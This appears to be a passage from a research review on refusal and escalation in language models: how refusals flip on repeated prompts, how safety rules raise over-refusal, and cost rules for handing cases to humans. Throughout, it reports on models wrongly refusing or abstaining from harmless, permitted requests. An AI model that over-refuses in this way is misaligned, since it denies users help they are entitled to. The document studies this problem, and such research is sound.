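A model sometimes refuses a prompt and then answers it when asked again in the same words. Jordan gave six of the models thousands of prompts from public test sets and repeated each refused prompt four times in new conversations. Of the refused prompts not classed as harmful, between 1.9% and 15.0%, depending on the model, drew both refusals and other replies in those four tries. Even a prompt that a model refused 90% of the time would draw both kinds of reply 34% of the time, so relatively few prompts had refusal rates well away from 0% or 100%. The count leaves out prompts that a model refused at first and then answered on all four tries, so asking again may overturn a larger share of refusals.

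For comparison, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision at least once on 32% of 876 harmful prompts. The study tried 20 combinations of random seed and sampling randomness, which gave each decision more chances to change, and counted a switch between full and partial refusal as a change.

It is less clear how often rewording a harmless request changes a refusal. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested nine models on about 10,700 prompts in total, including paraphrases of 2,000 harmless prompts. Two Llama 2 models refused around 60% of them, and the other seven refused 2% to 8%. The study's "confusion rate" combines several measures of how differently a model processes refused and accepted prompts, so it is not the share of refusals that a paraphrase overturns.

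The refusal counts only loosely limit the share of paraphrase groups in which wording changed the model's decision. Qwen3-8B refused 500 prompts. Wording changed its decision in a quarter of the 2,000 groups if each refused prompt came from a different group, but in almost none if the refusals filled whole groups. The researchers also identified refusals by phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", which can appear in helpful answers.

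### More safety instructions, more over-refusal

Detailed safety rules in the prompt make models refuse more requests of both kinds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, compared different amounts of safety text on three Qwen3 models. These are the results for the model with eight billion parameters:

| Set-up | Safe responses to harmful requests | Over-refusal, average of five test sets | Over-refusal on XSTest | Over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard |
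|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety text | 68.9% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 15.1% |
| One-sentence reminder | 84.2% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 40.9% |
| Access to detailed rules | 96.6% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 71.7% |
| Access to rules, with further training | 99.0% | 4.3% | 5.6% | 5.2% |

When the prompt contained a long list of rules, the models often matched harmless requests to rules that didn't apply. The prompts contained rules, not examples, so the results don't show that examples of refusals would have the same effect.

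Further training seems to have removed the trade-off, but the drop in average over-refusal comes entirely from OR-Bench-Hard. On the other four sets, over-refusal was slightly higher than with no safety text. The harmless requests used in training came from the wider OR-Bench collection, so the model had been trained on requests similar to those in OR-Bench-Hard.

### Why subtracting an offset suits refusal poorly

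Contextual calibration would make an assistant equally likely to answer or refuse an empty request, which it has no reason to refuse. This would cause wrong refusals, just as it made the moderation model flag a harmless post about gardening. Batch calibration would also cause them, because most real requests are harmless.

Answering a dangerous request can hurt someone, while refusing a harmless one usually wastes the user's time but can also deny someone urgent help. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety prompt raised the refusal rate on XSTest's unsafe prompts from 59.0% to 78.5% and on its harmless prompts from 13.2% to 24.0%. The log-odds of refusal rose by 0.93 and 0.73, much as if the safety prompt had added a similar offset to both.

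That is 39 more correct refusals and 27 more wrong ones, but real traffic has a different mix of safe and unsafe requests. If 2% of 1,000 requests were unsafe and the refusal rates stayed the same, the prompt would stop about four more unsafe answers and cause about 106 more wrong refusals. It would be worthwhile only if an unsafe answer did at least 27 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Most harmless requests don't look as dangerous as those in XSTest, so the ratio of wrong refusals to unsafe answers stopped would probably be lower in practice. The harm also varies from request to request, so no single offset is right for all of them.

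Moving the threshold also doesn't correct the misreading that causes many wrong refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that safety training links refusal to wording in harmful requests, including wording that is itself harmless. Kim and Kim tested this by adding the stock refusal sentence only to training responses whose requests contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama-3.1-8B answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, compared with 88% after training without the sentence. Because this error depends on the request's wording, one offset for the whole prompt cannot remove it without also making the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

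Kim and Kim also tested two published methods for reducing over-refusal on five trained versions of Llama. With SelfCD, which adjusts a model's word choices as it writes, the models answered 6 to 12 percentage points more of the harmless requests, but also 2 to 5 points more of the harmful requests on one test set. With SCANS, which adjusts a model's internal activity, they answered 8 to 14 points more of the requests on one of the two harmless test sets, with smaller and less consistent gains on the other. The share of harmful requests they answered changed by at most one point, so reducing over-refusal does not always require answering more harmful requests.

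## Escalating to a human

An assistant that approves loans or screens comments can often hand a case to a person instead of deciding it. Unlike refusal, this choice has a simple rule, because the best action depends only on how likely the model is to be right, how much harm an error would do, and how much work a review takes.

### When handing over is cheaper

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the rule by comparing two expected costs. Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, c_w the cost of a wrong answer and c_l the cost of the reviewer's time:

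cost of acting = (1 − p) × c_w

cost of escalating = c_l

Escalating is cheaper when c_l is less than (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to

escalate if p < 1 − c_l / c_w

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If it costs twenty times as much, the threshold is 95%.

The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies models that hand work to stronger models, and uses a formula with the probability that whoever takes over gets the case right in place of the 1. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the 75% threshold falls to 65%, because handing over prevents fewer errors.

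A model has to apply the rule to its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. Suppose a review costs 1 and an error costs 4, so the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. If it is right 80% of the time but estimates 70%, it escalates at a cost of 1, when acting would have had an expected cost of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If it is right 70% of the time but estimates 80%, it acts at an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, when escalating would have cost 1.

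Both models waste 0.2 per case, but the waste is less symmetrical when a model misjudges its confidence by more. A needless escalation wastes at most one review, which costs 1, while acting on an answer that is certain to be wrong wastes 3. Misjudged confidence wastes nothing if it doesn't change the decision. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time but puts its chance at 80% still acts, as it should.

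### The thresholds that models start with

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. In the first turn of each test, the model made a prediction and gave a one-sentence reason. In the second, it received that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate.

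In most runs, the first message also stated how reliable a simple rule was for cases of that kind, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. This gave the model a value for p, so the researchers could see how its escalation rate changed with the stated accuracy. They fitted a straight line to these rates and took the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% as the model's implicit threshold. The last column below applies the cost rule in reverse, to find the cost ratio for which each threshold would be right:

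| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none fits |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stays above 50% escalation even at a stated accuracy of 100%. The paper's introduction uses "threshold" in the opposite sense, where a lower threshold means more escalation. These prompts mentioned no costs, so no threshold in the table is wrong in itself. But a company whose errors cost four times as much as a review would get too few escalations from GPT-5-mini and too many from GPT-5-nano, although both come from OpenAI. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. The straight line is a rough summary,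 since some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured escalation again without the sentence about accuracy, to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of cases both without the sentence and when the sentence gave an accuracy of 85%, they put its self-estimate at 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 pairings of a model with a type of case. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

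An average can hide large errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the actual 78%, but it was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of comments.

The method assumes that removing the sentence leaves the model's threshold unchanged. If a model is simply more willing to act when the prompt contains no accuracy figure, the calculation counts this as overconfidence. So some of the 201 cases could come from a change in willingness to escalate.

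### Stating the costs and training on the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, and tested the effect of reasoning before the decision. They counted a decision as right if it followed the 75% rule:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
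| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Prompts without the cost statement gave no indication that the target was 75%, so the first and third rows partly measure how close each model's usual threshold happened to be to that target. The second and fourth rows give a fairer comparison because their prompts stated the costs. In that comparison, reasoning improved decisions by 15 points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini.

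Without a stated cost, reasoning did not help Qwen, because it escalated less even though its predictions became more accurate. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in models that plan a robot's actions. They gave the models instructions that a robot should not carry out, such as fetching an object that is not in the room. GPT-5.4 Mini held back on 14.2% of them with no reasoning and on 9.8% with the most reasoning.

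Training worked better than prompting when the prompt stated the accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations that take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The trained model made the right choice at least 98% of the time on every task, including the film task, which was not used in training. The prompt supplied both numbers the calculation needs, which makes this result less surprising.

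When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the trained model was right about 84% of the time. Training had taught it the rule but not how to judge its own accuracy, so it invented a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. The tests used cost ratios of 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50, which give thresholds of 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 90%, 95% and 98%. At the extreme ratios, an invented figure of 80% leads to the same action as most true accuracies, which hides the fault. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is close to many of the true accuracies, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

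### Telling an offset from an error in confidence

A model can escalate too rarely because it is too willing to act, or because it overestimates its accuracy. A simple formula shows why its decisions alone may not reveal which:

log-odds of escalating = s × (t − estimate)

Here t is the model's implicit threshold and s is how sharply its choice responds to its estimate of being right. If the estimate is always too high by an amount e, it equals p + e, and the formula becomes

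log-odds of escalating = s × (t − e − p)

The choice to escalate depends only on t − e, the model's threshold minus the amount by which it overestimates its accuracy. A model with a threshold of 75% that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points escalates the same cases as a well-calibrated model with a threshold of 65%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, in general, a constant error in confidence has the same effect as shifting the threshold.

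Bias calibration can therefore correct an offset in willingness to escalate and an error in confidence that is the same for every case. For example, if a model has accurate estimates, a threshold of 56% and s equal to 10, adding 10 × (0.75 − 0.56) = 1.9 to its log-odds of escalating moves the threshold to 75%. A case the model has a 70% chance of getting right then goes to a human 62% of the time instead of 20%.

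Subtracting a constant from a model's confidence cannot correct errors that differ between cases. GPT-5-mini's confidence was too low on some loan applications and too high on some comments, so any shift that helped with one group would make the other worse. A developer could use a separate correction for each group, but would need labelled cases from each to measure it. Separate corrections also fail if the model's confidence is the same for right and wrong answers within a group, because no threshold can then separate them.

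Shaikh's simulation shows how harmful such confident errors can be. The simulated weaker model monitored signs of failure and escalated when its estimated chance of success fell too low. Shaikh then made 30% of the failing cases look like successes. Overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37% even though the system needed more help.

Contextual and batch calibration also set the wrong target here, because both assume an even split between acting and escalating, whatever a review costs. It is safer for the developer to sort labelled cases by the model's log-odds of escalating, measure how often the model is right at each level, and escalate wherever accuracy is below the cost threshold. This corrects any constant offset and requires only that the model tend to favour escalation more when it is more likely to be wrong.

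### Learning when to escalate

A separate model can also learn when to escalate. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation. The language model first judges whether a post breaks a rule. It can answer yes or no, or report that the evidence or the rule itself is inconclusive. A small statistical model then estimates the chance that the answer is right, using the probabilities of the possible answers, the language model's stated confidence and any "inconclusive" reports. If that chance is too low, the post goes to a human.

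On a set of English texts judged by GPT-4o mini, this reduced escalations to 148, from 331 with the best simple measure, the gap in probability between the top two answers. Bachar and colleagues report that the cost fell from $132 to $38, while trusting every answer would have cost $127.

These dollar figures exaggerate the saving over trusting every answer. The cost formula adds a cost for each error that gets through and also subtracts a credit for each error a reviewer catches, so it counts every caught error twice. The reported scores imply that about 105 of the 148 escalated answers were wrong, and that the whole test set of about 900 had 150 wrong answers. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error, so 148 reviews cost as much as 95 errors. Escalation therefore saved the cost of about ten errors. Escalating by the simple measure caught about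 117 errors, but the 331 reviews cost as much as 212 errors, so it was much worse than never escalating.

The double credit also rewards escalating too much. When a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, the rule above gives a threshold of 36%, but Bachar and colleagues chose thresholds of around 50%.

Results on short videos were mixed. The learned model lowered the reported cost for GPT-4o mini from $37 to $22, but for three open models it did no better than using the gap between the top two answers. It needs labelled decisions for training, about 3,500 for the texts and 800 for the videos. Having the language model reason first made it more confident and less well calibrated, so the reported results are from runs without reasoning.

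Handing over to a stronger model is a similar problem, except that it can happen partway through an answer. Shaikh tested this on 257 programming tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could hand over to a 7-billion-parameter one. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone, and the large one solved 80.9%. Handing over as soon as the small model's estimated chance of success fell below a fixed level solved 74.7%. Letting the small model finish before deciding took 43% more generated text to reach about the same accuracy. The gain would be different with a human reviewer, whose time matters much more than the computation spent on a partial answer.

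### Examples of holding back

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, Bachar and colleagues, and Shaikh do not vary the demonstrations in the prompt. No published experiment appears to test whether the share or order of escalated examples changes how often a model hands over to a human. The closest evidence is about abstention, where a model declines to answer or act but a human doesn't necessarily take over.

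In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters questions about dates and events, some of which had no answer in the accompanying text. The prompt contained an example with an answer, an example labelled "No Answer", both or neither. All four versions told the model to write "No Answer" if there was no correct answer.

When the only example in the prompt was labelled "No Answer", the model abstained more often, whether or not it should have. An offset towards abstaining could explain this, and so could majority label bias, since "No Answer" was the only label in the prompt. The results show no clear recency bias, because when both examples were present, with "No Answer" last, the model behaved almost as it did with only the answered example. The test used one small model and one example of each kind, so it cannot separate the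 effect of the label from that of the particular question.

Yeke and colleagues found much larger changes in their robot planners, using eight examples of holding back and one of acting. They also tried a written policy on when to hold back:

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Written policy | 90.8% | 88.3% |
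| Written policy and examples | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The prompt with examples raised the log-odds of holding back by 3.8 for Gemini and 2.9 for GPT-5.4 Mini. That prompt also introduced permission for the planners to hold back, so the increase can't all be attributed to the examples. Adding examples to the written policy, which already gave this permission, raised the rates of holding back by only 2.8 and 0.3 points, respectively.

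Every test instruction was one the robot should not carry out, so a planner that never acted would have scored 100%. Yeke and colleagues therefore could not measure how often the examples stopped a robot from carrying out reasonable instructions. Three Yes verdicts among four examples made a grader accept too many answers, and eight refusals among nine examples could likewise make a planner hold back too often.

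Patient messages are a more realistic case because some labels send the message to a clinician. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) gave models zero, one or three examples for each of four labels: self-care, a routine visit, urgent review by a clinician and emergency care. Half of the examples were therefore urgent or emergency cases, compared with 21% of the 300 test messages. A model biased toward the label frequencies in the examples would send too many patients for urgent care, though Zhou and Li consider this a less serious error than missing an emergency. Because the examples were always balanced across the labels, the study cannot show how a different mix would change the number of referrals.

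Other parts of the prompt can change abstention too. According to *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding an "Unknown" option makes models abstain too often, and renaming the option "Triangular" or "Cerulean" does not change the rate. Simply giving an assistant a way to transfer a case might therefore cause some transfers. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested the effect of earlier messages when the evidence was neutral. A confident earlier reply from the assistant lowered abstention by 32 points in a Gemma model, and a user who insisted on a claim raised it by 41 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss. The second result may have a simpler cause, because the user asked the model to confirm the claim and the study counted failure to confirm it as abstention.

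Research on customer-service agents has looked mainly at whether transfers to a human are correct. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) counts a correct transfer as a separate outcome from success or failure. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that over 90% of its agent's transfers were correct, and that the agent made over 90% of the transfers it should have. Neither figure measures how the agent would behave with different examples in its prompt.

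In *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), fixed rules, not the language model, determine whether the agent transfers a conversation to a human. Signals from the conversation can lead the agent to propose a transfer, which the rules then allow or block based on a record of earlier clarifications and requests for a human. Biased examples could still change which transfers the agent proposes. The rules would block proposals that did not meet their conditions, but they could not start a transfer that the agent had failed to propose.
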